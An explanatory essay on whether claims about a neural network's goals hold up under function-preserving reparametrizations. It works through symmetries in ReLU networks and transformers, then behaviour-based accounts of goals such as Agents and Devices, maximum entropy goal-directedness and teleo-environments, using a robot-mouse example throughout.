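# Are claims about a neural network's goals independent of how its internals are described?

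## How a network can be rewritten without changing what it does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Training changes these constants a little at a time until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text or steering a robot through a maze. People then tend to describe the result as they would an animal or a person, saying that the maze robot "wants the cheese" or that the language model "is trying to please its user". Such statements are goal ascriptions, or claims that a system represents, wants or pursues some outcome. Much AI safety research depends on whether they are true.

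Many different sets of parameters give the same function. If a claim about a network's goals holds for one set and fails for another, although the two networks respond identically to every possible input, it is hard to say what the claim was about. How much this matters depends on what a goal is. Some writers look for goals in behaviour, some in a state inside the network, and some in a causal role, while others hold that goals exist only relative to how an observer divides up the system. All of them need to know which rewritings are possible, and fairly elementary algebra is enough to work that out.

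### A small network and its double

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, which make up most of the constants that training adjusts. The layer then usually adds a constant called a bias to each entry and, in most cases, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A very common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The list of numbers a layer holds while the network processes an input is an activation, and each place in the list is a hidden unit. A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to its actions or action probabilities. To find out what an activation contains, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts one property from the activation. A linear probe multiplies each entry by some number and adds up the results.

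A robot mouse runs up a corridor and must turn left or right at the end. Just before the output, the network that steers it holds two numbers, h = (c, w). The number c is +1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The number w is +1 if a wall narrows the left passage and −1 if a wall narrows the right one. The readout weights are W = (2, 1), so the output is 2c + w, and the mouse turns right when this is positive. Because c has twice the weight of w, the mouse always turns toward the cheese, wherever the wall is.

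If the layer instead holds h′ = Dh = (c + w, w), where D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the readout must become W′ = WD⁻¹ = (2, −1). The output is unchanged, because 2(c + w) − w = 2c + w.

| Cheese | Wall | h | h′ | Output, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | left | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |
| right | right | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| left | left | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| left | right | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | −3 |

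The statement "Unit 1 encodes only the cheese" is true of the original network but false of the rewritten one, where unit 1 is 0 in two of the four situations and the cheese is on opposite sides in those two. The angle between the cheese and wall directions also changes. In the original network, moving the cheese pushes the activation along (1, 0) and moving the wall pushes it along (0, 1), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. In the rewritten network, the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. Anyone who used that cosine to measure how separately a network handles cheese and wall would get quite different results for two networks that always make the same turns. The cheese's side can still be read linearly from the rewritten network without error, because the probe (1, −1) gives (c + w) − w = c.

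More generally, when h feeds into a purely linear step, it can be multiplied by any invertible matrix D without changing the output, provided that D⁻¹ is multiplied into the weights that follow (Cain 2026, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*). Cain tested this on a small trained network that recognises handwritten digits. The predictions agreed on every test image, but the cosines between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and the lists of each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean overlap of 0.72 (where 1 would mean identical lists).

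A reparametrization is a reversible change to a network's weights or internal coordinates that leaves its outputs the same on every input. A symmetry is a family of reparametrizations in which doing two in a row, or undoing one, gives another member of the family. Physicists call this freedom "gauge freedom", and much of the machine learning literature also uses the phrase. A quantity or claim is invariant if reparametrization doesn't change its value or truth value. It is covariant if it changes with the coordinates by a fixed rule, so that anyone who knows the change of coordinates can translate it exactly.

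The mouse's turns are invariant, and so is the fact that some linear probe recovers the cheese side, but the cosine is not. The cheese direction and the cheese probe are both covariant, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) emphasizes that they follow different rules. A direction v becomes Dv, while a probe p becomes pD⁻¹. Both happened to be (1, 0) in the old coordinates, so they were easy to mistake for the same object. After the change, the direction is still (1, 0) and the probe is (1, −1).

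The definition requires a change to preserve the network's output on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also surveys looser definitions, which require a change to preserve the output only on a given batch of data, or on average over some distribution. Two networks that match only in this looser sense may give different outputs on an unfamiliar input, so they need not share a policy.

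### Which rewritings are exact

Cain's rule covers a linear step, but most of a real network is nonlinear, and the nonlinear parts limit which D can be used.

The oldest known symmetry is that a layer's hidden units can be reordered without changing the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of just ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. ReLU units can also be rescaled. Since ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the output. A negative factor would not work, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. Units that use the S-shaped tanh function can't be rescaled this way, but one can flip the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights.

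In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) pose the general question of which invertible matrices A have a matrix B such that applying A and then the nonlinearity gives the same result as applying the nonlinearity and then B. Every invertible A meets this condition when there is no nonlinearity, but with a ReLU only permutations combined with positive rescaling do.

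A ReLU after h would rule out the matrix D from the mouse example. Suppose the wall is on the right. With the cheese on the right, h = (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). With the cheese on the left, h = (−1, −1), which becomes (0, 0). A readout can still distinguish these two outputs. In the new coordinates, the same situations give (0, −1) and (−2, −1), and the ReLU sends both to (0, 0), so no choice of readout weights can recover which side the cheese is on.

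Godfrey and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave as the algebra predicts. They took a small image classifier, transformed the weights of one layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a permutation with positive rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

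Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have larger symmetries, because more of their internal steps are linear. An attention head decides how much each token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on each other token. It multiplies the activation xᵢ of one token by a matrix of query weights W_Q, multiplies the activation xⱼ of another by a matrix of key weights W_K, and takes the inner product of the two results as a score. Written out with activations as rows, the score is xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ, up to a constant factor. The two matrices enter only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. As SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, spells out, for any invertible matrix A one can therefore make the replacement

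W_Q → W_Q A,  W_K → W_K A⁻ᵀ

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The product becomes W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, which is W_Q W_Kᵀ again, and every score stays put. (François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations and reflections here, but that is because they apply the same matrix to queries and keys. Once the keys get the inverse transpose, the restriction falls away.)

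The value and output weights, which carry content out of the head, can be rewritten in the same way, and whole heads can be reordered. This freedom exists wherever a model stores one matrix as the product of two. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, stores its correction to a weight matrix as a product BA. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how replacing B with Bg⁻¹ and A with gA leaves that correction unchanged for any invertible matrix g.

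Many models restrict the query-key freedom. LLaMA and Qwen, for example, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position in the text. The matrix A must be compatible with all of these rotations. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that this typically leaves only a separate rotation and scaling within each pair of coordinates. The value-output freedom is unaffected, although query heads that share one set of values must also share the change of basis (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), a paper on detecting copied models, describes a transformation of this kind that changes the query and key weights but leaves the attention output exactly the same.

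Reciprocal scalings alone can distort some common measurements. Researchers sometimes judge which parts of a network matter by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in each part's weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, as long as the relevant gradients are not zero, one can choose scales that rank the heads of a standard attention layer in any order by this measure without changing the function. A claim such as "head 7 matters most for seeking reward" would therefore be very weak evidence of what the network computes if it were based only on raw gradient size.

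The remaining symmetry is the most far-reaching because it affects nearly every weight matrix in the model. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and adds its result back in. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that rotating the whole stream by an orthogonal matrix R (one that preserves all lengths and angles) need not change the model's predictions. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations, is multiplied by R on the right, as is each matrix that writes to the stream, along with its bias. Each matrix that reads from the stream, including the final readout, is multiplied by Rᵀ on the left, which undoes the rotation.

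This works only under certain conditions, and the main one comes from normalization, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. RMSNorm divides the stream vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change, so rotating and normalizing can happen in either order. (RMSNorm usually also has a learned gain for each coordinate, which has to move into the next weight matrix first.) The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction of the all-ones vector. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) derives that the rotation must leave this vector unchanged in a LayerNorm model. Ashkboos and colleagues first convert the LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one, which is strictly speaking a slightly different architecture but allows any rotation R.

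Each block adds its output to what is already in the stream, so the two must be in the same coordinates. The embeddings, layers and readout must therefore also share a single rotation R, as *ARO* (2026) stresses. Using a different rotation for each block requires an extra matrix in the path that carries the stream past the block. The nonlinearities inside the blocks pose little obstacle. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity is applied and the output weights restore it afterwards, so the hidden units hold the same values as in the original network.

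Researchers have applied such rewrites to real language models. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models in this way so that they can run on 4-bit numbers, and Ashkboos and colleagues rotate them to find rows and columns that they can delete with little loss of performance. Wang and Wang applied valid transformations of the attention weights to GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the outputs stayed the same to machine precision, while invalid transformations produced large errors.

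The redundant dimensions are a small share of all parameters. Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 in the smallest GPT-2, or 1.3% of its 117 million parameters. The attention heads account for 1,179,648 of these, which fits Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million for a model of similar size, and rotations of the residual stream account for the other 293,761. (His figure for LLaMA, 201 million, must be too high, since it includes query-key changes that are not possible with rotary embeddings.) But even a small number of dimensions allows extensive rewriting, because a generic rotation of the stream changes practically every number in it.

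Wang and Wang prove that the list of symmetries is complete for attention, under mild conditions on the weights. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that tanh networks have no symmetries other than shuffles and sign changes, again under certain conditions. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries that belong to no general family. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere if a = 0 and b = 0, and also if a = 0 and b = −1, but no shuffling or rescaling turns one setting into the other. A claim that holds under every symmetry on the list could therefore, in principle, still fail for an equivalent network that those symmetries don't reach.

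### New weights or new words

So far, rewriting a network has meant giving the same architecture new weights that produce the same behaviour. The mouse example fits this description if h comes directly from a linear layer, say h = Ux, because one can then replace U with DU and (2, 1) with (2, −1). A researcher could also use D to describe the network differently without changing it. The hardware would still hold c and w, but the researcher would record c + w and w.

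*Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction from physics between active transformations, which move an object, and passive ones, which change the coordinate system used to describe it. We have to find out by experiment whether a law still holds after an active transformation. A passive symmetry holds by definition, because the world does not depend on the notation used to describe it.

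Redescription allows far more transformations than rewriting does, because a redescription only needs to be reversible. A rewriting must produce weights that the architecture can use, so each ReLU and each normalization step narrows the options. If a ReLU follows h, the mouse's D no longer works as a change of weights, but it still works as a change of description. In the new notation, the step after h applies D⁻¹ to return to the old coordinates, then the ReLU, then D. The map doesn't have to be a matrix, since any reversible function of the activations, however complicated, gives a faithful redescription in this sense.

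The difference between rewriting a network and redescribing it affects how much one can conclude when a claim does not survive the change. A notebook entry called *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a hypothetical network in which unit 37 represents a grandmother's face, and suggests that there will be "completely equivalent networks where no one unit does so". This is less clear if the units are ReLUs, because the standard symmetries would move the face to another unit or rescale unit 37's values, but would not spread the face across several units. A redescription could easily do that. Whether this counts against the original claim depends on whether the architecture or training makes some axes special, which is called having a preferred basis.

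The argument is stronger for rewritings proper, which change the weights but preserve the function. Yao and colleagues hold that if such a change alters the value of some quantity, that quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the function. They accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that facts about those weights are facts about the actual network. But they hold that such a fact belongs to those weights together with the procedure that produced them, and that anyone who wants to claim more has to show that it holds across random seeds and training runs. That seems right, and it allows a goal ascription to be true of one trained network without being true of every network with the same behaviour. Anyone who ascribes a goal should therefore say whether the claim is about one trained network or about every network that behaves the same way.

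Rewriting a network without changing its function can change the results of an interpretability method. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a proposal to define interpretability by symmetry, under which any difference between the explanations of two equivalent descriptions comes from the interpreter's choices. It objects that the proposal lacks an account of how violating this symmetry leads to an actual failure. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) shows one way this can happen. Karasan took a method that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question, and rotated the model's hidden coordinates while keeping its function fixed. The rotation changed the method's verdicts at a median rate of 26%, while rerunning the method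 with a new random seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 verdicts.

### The test for a goal ascription

Under Karasan's criterion, a statistic is a property of a model's function only if it stays the same under every function-preserving rewriting that the architecture permits. Claims about a network's goals need a similar criterion, but the range of rewritings has to stay open, because people who define goals differently also disagree about which descriptions are equivalent. Someone who thinks a goal is a pattern in behaviour will accept any network with the same policy as equivalent, while someone who thinks it is a state of this particular mechanism may accept only a shuffling of the units.

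A goal can also be described in more than one way. We can say the mouse's goal assigns 1 point to each piece of cheese or 10 points, and its choices will be the same. A claim that it has the 10-point goal and not the 1-point goal would therefore be ill defined even if the network were never rewritten.

A goal ascription is well defined if it has the same truth value under every equivalent description of the network, and if the goal it names does not depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent goal descriptions. It may mention coordinates if it is covariant, meaning that it changes to match them. For example, "the probe (1, 0) reads the cheese side" can qualify if it becomes "the probe (1, −1) reads the cheese side" when the coordinates change. "Unit 1 encodes only the cheese" fails if D is permitted. If a ReLU follows h and only changes of weights count, D is ruled out, but swapping the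 two units is still allowed and puts the wall signal in unit 1. The weaker claim that some single unit encodes only the cheese remains true under such swaps and rescalings.

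## The view that goals are read from behaviour

People usually say that the mouse wants the cheese because they have watched it turn toward the cheese, wherever the cheese was, and expect it to do so again, not because they have looked at its hidden units. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind, above all Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that having a goal consists in such patterns of behaviour. On their view, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, a being has certain beliefs and desires if what it does and says makes sense as the rational behaviour of someone with those beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, add that the view requires only a pattern in the behaviour as a whole, with no internal counterpart such as a particular neuron that stands for the desire.

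### Why behaviour might be enough

Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires. The intentional stance doesn't help with a falling stone. As Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, we could say the stone "wants to reach the ground", but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is more useful for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network can choose strong moves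 without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and a good guide to its play.

On this view, goals can be more than a convenient way of talking. Dennett argued in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns" that a pattern is really present in some data if the data have a description shorter than a list of every item. Such a description exists whether or not anyone notices it. Someone who calculated every voltage in the robot mouse could predict its next turn without noticing that it always goes to the cheese. But they would have to start again for a mouse with a different chip, and they would miss that both mice go to the cheese.

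Inspecting a network's internals may also leave open questions that behaviour can answer. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. Both states can guide action, and both have to fit with the rest of what one takes to be true, so a probe that finds a state of this general kind in a language model hasn't shown which of the two it is. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same when the stakes change, while acceptance varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede suspect that desires are similar, and that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it wants.

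Interpretationism does not imply that every chatbot has goals. Goldstein and Levinstein examined whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and found the data inconclusive. The clearest candidates for having goals are language agents, programs that connect a language model to a memory and let it act over time. One simulated character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and *AI Wellbeing* treats the character's behaviour as well suited to an interpretationist analysis.

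### One step to invariance

Let G be any rule that maps a policy to a claim about its goals. If two sets of weights θ and θ′ produce the same output on every input, they have the same policy, π_θ = π_θ′, so G(π_θ) = G(π_θ′).

The argument does not require knowing which symmetries the network has. It covers shuffles, rotations and rescalings, as well as the hidden ReLU symmetries that belong to no general family. It even covers replacing the network with one of a different architecture, provided that the two always respond alike. The inputs and outputs must keep their meaning, however. If an engineer rewired the motors so that a positive number meant "left", the mouse would run away from the cheese, but that would be a change in its behaviour rather than a reparametrization.

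All of this assumes that G depends only on the policy and its surroundings. But "well predicted by treating it as pursuing the goal" is vague until we specify how well, and compared with what. Several groups have given mathematical answers, and the differences between them affect what a goal ascription is about.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison a contest between two families of hypotheses. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is something that chooses outputs in order to score well on some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each family assigns a probability to the actions an observer has seen, given the inputs the system received. Call these probabilities M_d for the devices and M_g for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

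P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_d and M_g are each averages over a whole family. Some device rule may well reproduce a given path exactly, but M_d also averages over many other device rules whose predictions were different. A goal that singles out the path in advance can therefore score higher than the device family.

The test used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules depended only on what was directly in front of the system and on its last move, which gives 24 possible contexts and over 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters moved the system along various paths and computed how improbable each path was under each family. The values below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower value means a better fit.

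| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds for the detour to the blue balloon are higher, at nearly 100,000 to 1, although it took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. They are higher because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a blind rule would probably not have reached it. Random movement fits neither family well, and the device family is favoured with a probability of 0.92.

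Another path shows how much the classification depends on the observer's list of hypotheses. The system headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. On a score where lower is better, the device family got 64.5 and agents that stick to one goal got 92.1, so the system was classified as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3, and the same path became overwhelming evidence of agency. They accept this kind of dependence and call their definition of agency relative for that reason. An observer's background knowledge and computing power can legitimately affect the priors.

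Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior over all possible programs, in which a program of length ℓ gets weight 2^(−ℓ). This prior makes the agent and device families harder to tell apart. Any agent can be written as a device by adding an interpreter, a fixed-length piece of code that works out the best action for a given goal, so the agent family's advantage can never exceed a fixed bound, however long one watches. They suggest a prior that also penalizes slow programs, since planning takes time, but such a prior needs its own adjustment to keep everything from looking like an agent.

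None of these choices refers to the weights inside the system. Even the prior over programs sums over every program that would produce the observed behaviour, without singling out the one the hardware runs. Rotating the network's internals therefore doesn't change the verdict about its goals, although different observers can reach different verdicts.

### Goal-directedness as a number

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two families with a single scale. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a proposed goal predicts the system's decisions than chance does.

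The goal is a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. To predict from U alone, one needs some idea of how competent the system is, and a fair test shouldn't assume that it is perfect. So for every level of expected utility that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the most random policy is the one that adds no assumptions beyond the level of success.) These policies form a set Π_U. The score of the actual policy π is

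MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom D|) ) ]

D stands for each of the system's decisions in turn, Pa_D is whatever the decision depends on, such as what the system observes, and |dom D| is the number of available options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the decisions, and the second measures how well a uniformly random guess predicts them.

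Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With a single decision, the policies in Π_U choose each option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues utility. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8, which gives β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin flip gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

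The mouse from the previous section, which computes 2c + w, therefore scores 0.69 for cheese in either set of coordinates. If the four combinations of cheese and wall are equally likely, it ends up in the wider passage exactly half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of getting there. The network contains w, which pushes every output toward the wider side, but w never changes which way the mouse turns, so it adds nothing to the MEG score.

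MEG also passes the other half of the test for a well-defined ascription, because equivalent ways of writing down the goal get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U with aU + b leaves the score unchanged for any nonzero a. Cheese worth 10 points and cheese worth 1 point give the same result, because the best-fitting β shrinks to compensate. Under an older method that plugs in the utility function with β fixed at 1, the average log probability for the perfect mouse is −0.13 with U and −0.018 with 2U, although the mouse's behaviour and goal are the same.

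However, the proof allows a to be negative, which reverses the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score as a measure of how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident, and they mention a simple repair: making the score negative when the system does worse than chance. Anyone who wants to ascribe a goal to the mouse, rather than just behaviour that depends systematically on the cheese, needs this repair.

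If the goal is unknown, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for a target region of one square, then two, three and four. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the policy was trying to reach the region. The best score over all the utility functions they searched stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it had been optimized for.

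The search over utility functions must be limited. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can always define a goal of doing exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that exclude the system's actions, so a score is always relative to the variables chosen.

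### Goals and beliefs in one package

In the examples so far, the observer knew what world the system was in and only had to find its goal. But someone who runs toward an empty fridge may want food and wrongly believe the fridge contains some. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) therefore attributes beliefs and a goal together.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) represents a system's behaviour as a transducer. A transducer consists only of a probability distribution over the system's next output and a rule that gives a new transducer once the system has produced an output and received an input. The new transducer describes how the system would behave from then on. A policy is a transducer that takes in sensor values and outputs actions.

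A teleo-environment is a transducer that takes in the system's actions and puts out sensor values, together with a signal that is either ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success. The system never receives this signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. McGregor and colleagues say that, regardless of the real environment, an observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system whose policy is optimal for it. The teleo-environment then describes the world the system takes itself to be in and what it is trying to bring about there.

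An attribution of this sort should remain consistent over time. If the mouse acts as though it believes something now, its later actions should fit that belief and whatever it has learned since. McGregor and colleagues prove that such consistency is possible, using an update they call value-laden filtering. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any step the updated policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but it conditions on the action, the sensor value and the signal ⊥ (no success), even if the system has just succeeded.

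Their example makes the reason clear. Suppose that a system succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and moves to situation X. Otherwise it fails and moves to situation Y. It can't tell X from Y. A further success in X requires action A, while success in Y requires action B. An outside observer would bet on X. If the system does A, however, its chance of having succeeded at least once remains 0.9, because A achieves nothing new in X and fails in Y. If it does B, and B always works in Y, the chance rises to 1. So the best system acts as if it were certain to be in Y. The beliefs that make sense of its behaviour are not the ones that best fit its evidence, because the goal has shaped them. (One can restore ordinary Bayesian updating by attributing a slightly different teleo-environment, in which success can happen only once. Behaviour does not settle which of the two attributions is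 right.)

McGregor and colleagues show that every system can be interpreted in this way, although some of the interpretations are trivial. If success is guaranteed whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including that of a random number generator. A teleo-environment specifies a behaviour if that behaviour and no other is optimal for it, and the behaviours that can be specified are exactly the deterministic ones. Given any deterministic policy, one can build a world in which the slightest departure from it makes success impossible. A policy that sometimes chooses at random can't be specified, because its chance of success is an average over deterministic policies. If that average is as high as possible, each policy in the mixture must do equally well, so the random policy isn't the only optimal one.

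Many teleo-environments specify the same deterministic policy, even though that policy is the only optimal one in each. The mouse's turns are uniquely optimal if success means getting cheese, and also if it means avoiding a trap that the mouse expects on the side away from the cheese. In standard decision theory, utility functions that represent the same preferences are related by fairly simple transformations, such as multiplying by a positive number. McGregor and colleagues note that the teleo-environments that specify one policy can be very different in character, and that nothing so simple seems to relate them.

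The theorem poses a problem for attempts to separate agents from everything else by their behaviour, as McGregor and colleagues note with reference to *Agents and Devices*. If every deterministic behaviour is the best way to achieve something, optimality alone can't distinguish agents. Orseau and colleagues reach their verdicts by starting from a short list of goals and a definite family of devices. This seems reasonable, since "it believes that it must do exactly what it does" is hardly ever a useful prediction, but it makes the verdicts depend heavily on a preference for simple or natural goals. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework has no way to rank interpretations, and suspect that accounting for a system's limited memory and computing power may provide one.

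### Cheese that isn't there

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they criticise MEG with two variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that the definition would make any system goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so every possible mouse looks expert at reaching it.

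This criticism of the formula fails. When all policies earn the same expected utility, the most random policy that earns it is the uniform one, so Π_U contains only that policy. The formula then compares a uniform guess with itself and gives 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that the score is 0 without cheese, but they object that 0 is also the highest score available there, which would make all behaviours equally goal-directed. The behaviours do score equally, but a score of 0 means that none of them is goal-directed.

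They are less sure about the black hole, because MacDermott and colleagues state their result for outcomes that the decision can't causally affect, and the causal diagram could include arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from there to the black hole. The proof still applies with those arrows, because it requires only that every policy earn the same utility, which is assumed here. If the mouse cared how soon it fell in, the policies would no longer earn the same utility, and a positive score could be correct.

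A hungry mouse in a maze without cheese presumably still wants cheese, yet its MEG score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues would agree that this proves little about the mouse, because they take MEG to measure the evidence that a set of variables provides, and the mouse could have a goal that those variables don't reveal. An interpretationist can say that the desire consists in what the mouse would do if there were cheese. Ascribing the desire is then a claim about the mouse's whole policy, and its behaviour in one maze shows only part of that policy.

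The score also doesn't distinguish poor ability from lack of effort. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try its hardest and find the cheese 80% of the time. Another could find it every time but has the same success rate because it doesn't always try. Both score 0.19. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to separate such cases, which Rajcic and Søgaard describe as a possible remedy for their own examples. The method is to estimate a system's capabilities in controlled tasks, work out the best performance those capabilities allow, and compare it with what the system actually does. The first mouse would count as fully committed and the second as half-hearted. The capability estimates also come from behaviour, so a reparametrization doesn't change them either.

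### The lookup table

The best-known objection to reading minds from behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would converse as well as a person, but all the intelligence in it would belong to the people who wrote the stored conversations. The same objection applies to goals. A table that lists the right move for every possible history would run a maze for cheese exactly as a planner does, but nothing inside it would compare outcomes or represent the cheese as something to get.

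Interpretationists sometimes reply that such a table could not exist. With six possible observations per step, a table for 50 steps needs about 8 × 10³⁸ rows, and anything that behaves flexibly in a realistically large world must use some shortcut. This is true, and it explains why behaviour is normally good evidence about mechanism. But it does not answer Block, because interpretationism is meant to explain what a goal is, and that explanation should also apply to machines that could not exist.

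Interpretationists can also accept the result. They can say that the table has a goal in the only sense that matters for predicting it, and that we are merely surprised by how it works. McGregor and colleagues are more cautious. They ask when a system behaves as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. Their as-if theory is meant to be useful even if some philosophers are right that thermostats are not agents.

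Block's argument challenges the assumption that systems with identical behaviour have the same goals. It does not show that goal ascriptions based on behaviour are ill defined, since such an ascription is true of the planner if and only if it is true of the table, however anyone rewrites either of them. Someone who thinks that the planner has a goal and the table doesn't must say which internal difference matters and show that it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Interpretationists don't need to show this, because they don't ascribe different goals to systems that behave identically.

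### Situations nobody has tried

The one-step proof assumes that two networks agree on every input, but nobody observes a network on every input. A second robot mouse might compute 2c − w from the original c and w, where the first computes 2c + w. The two mice turn the same way in all four combinations of cheese and wall, so no test of their turns that includes cheese can distinguish them. If the cheese is removed and both networks then set c to 0, the first mouse always turns toward the wider passage and the second toward the narrower one.

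The two mice are not reparametrizations of each other, so the example does not undermine the proof. They had different policies, and an interpretationist can say that they had different goals. "It wants cheese most, and room to move if there is no cheese" fits the first mouse in every situation described so far, while a description of the second mouse's goals has to include a preference for tight spaces. The example does affect how confidently anyone can ascribe goals after a finite number of trials.

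A measure such as MEG depends on the situations a policy is tested in as well as on the policy itself. The first mouse scores 0 for seeking the wider passage when there is cheese in the maze, and 0.69 when there isn't. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two policies that differ only in their first move can get arbitrarily different scores if that move leads them to spend their time in different parts of the world. Rewriting the network changes neither the policy nor the world, so each score stays the same, but a claim about how goal-directed a system is must also specify which situations the score is averaged over.

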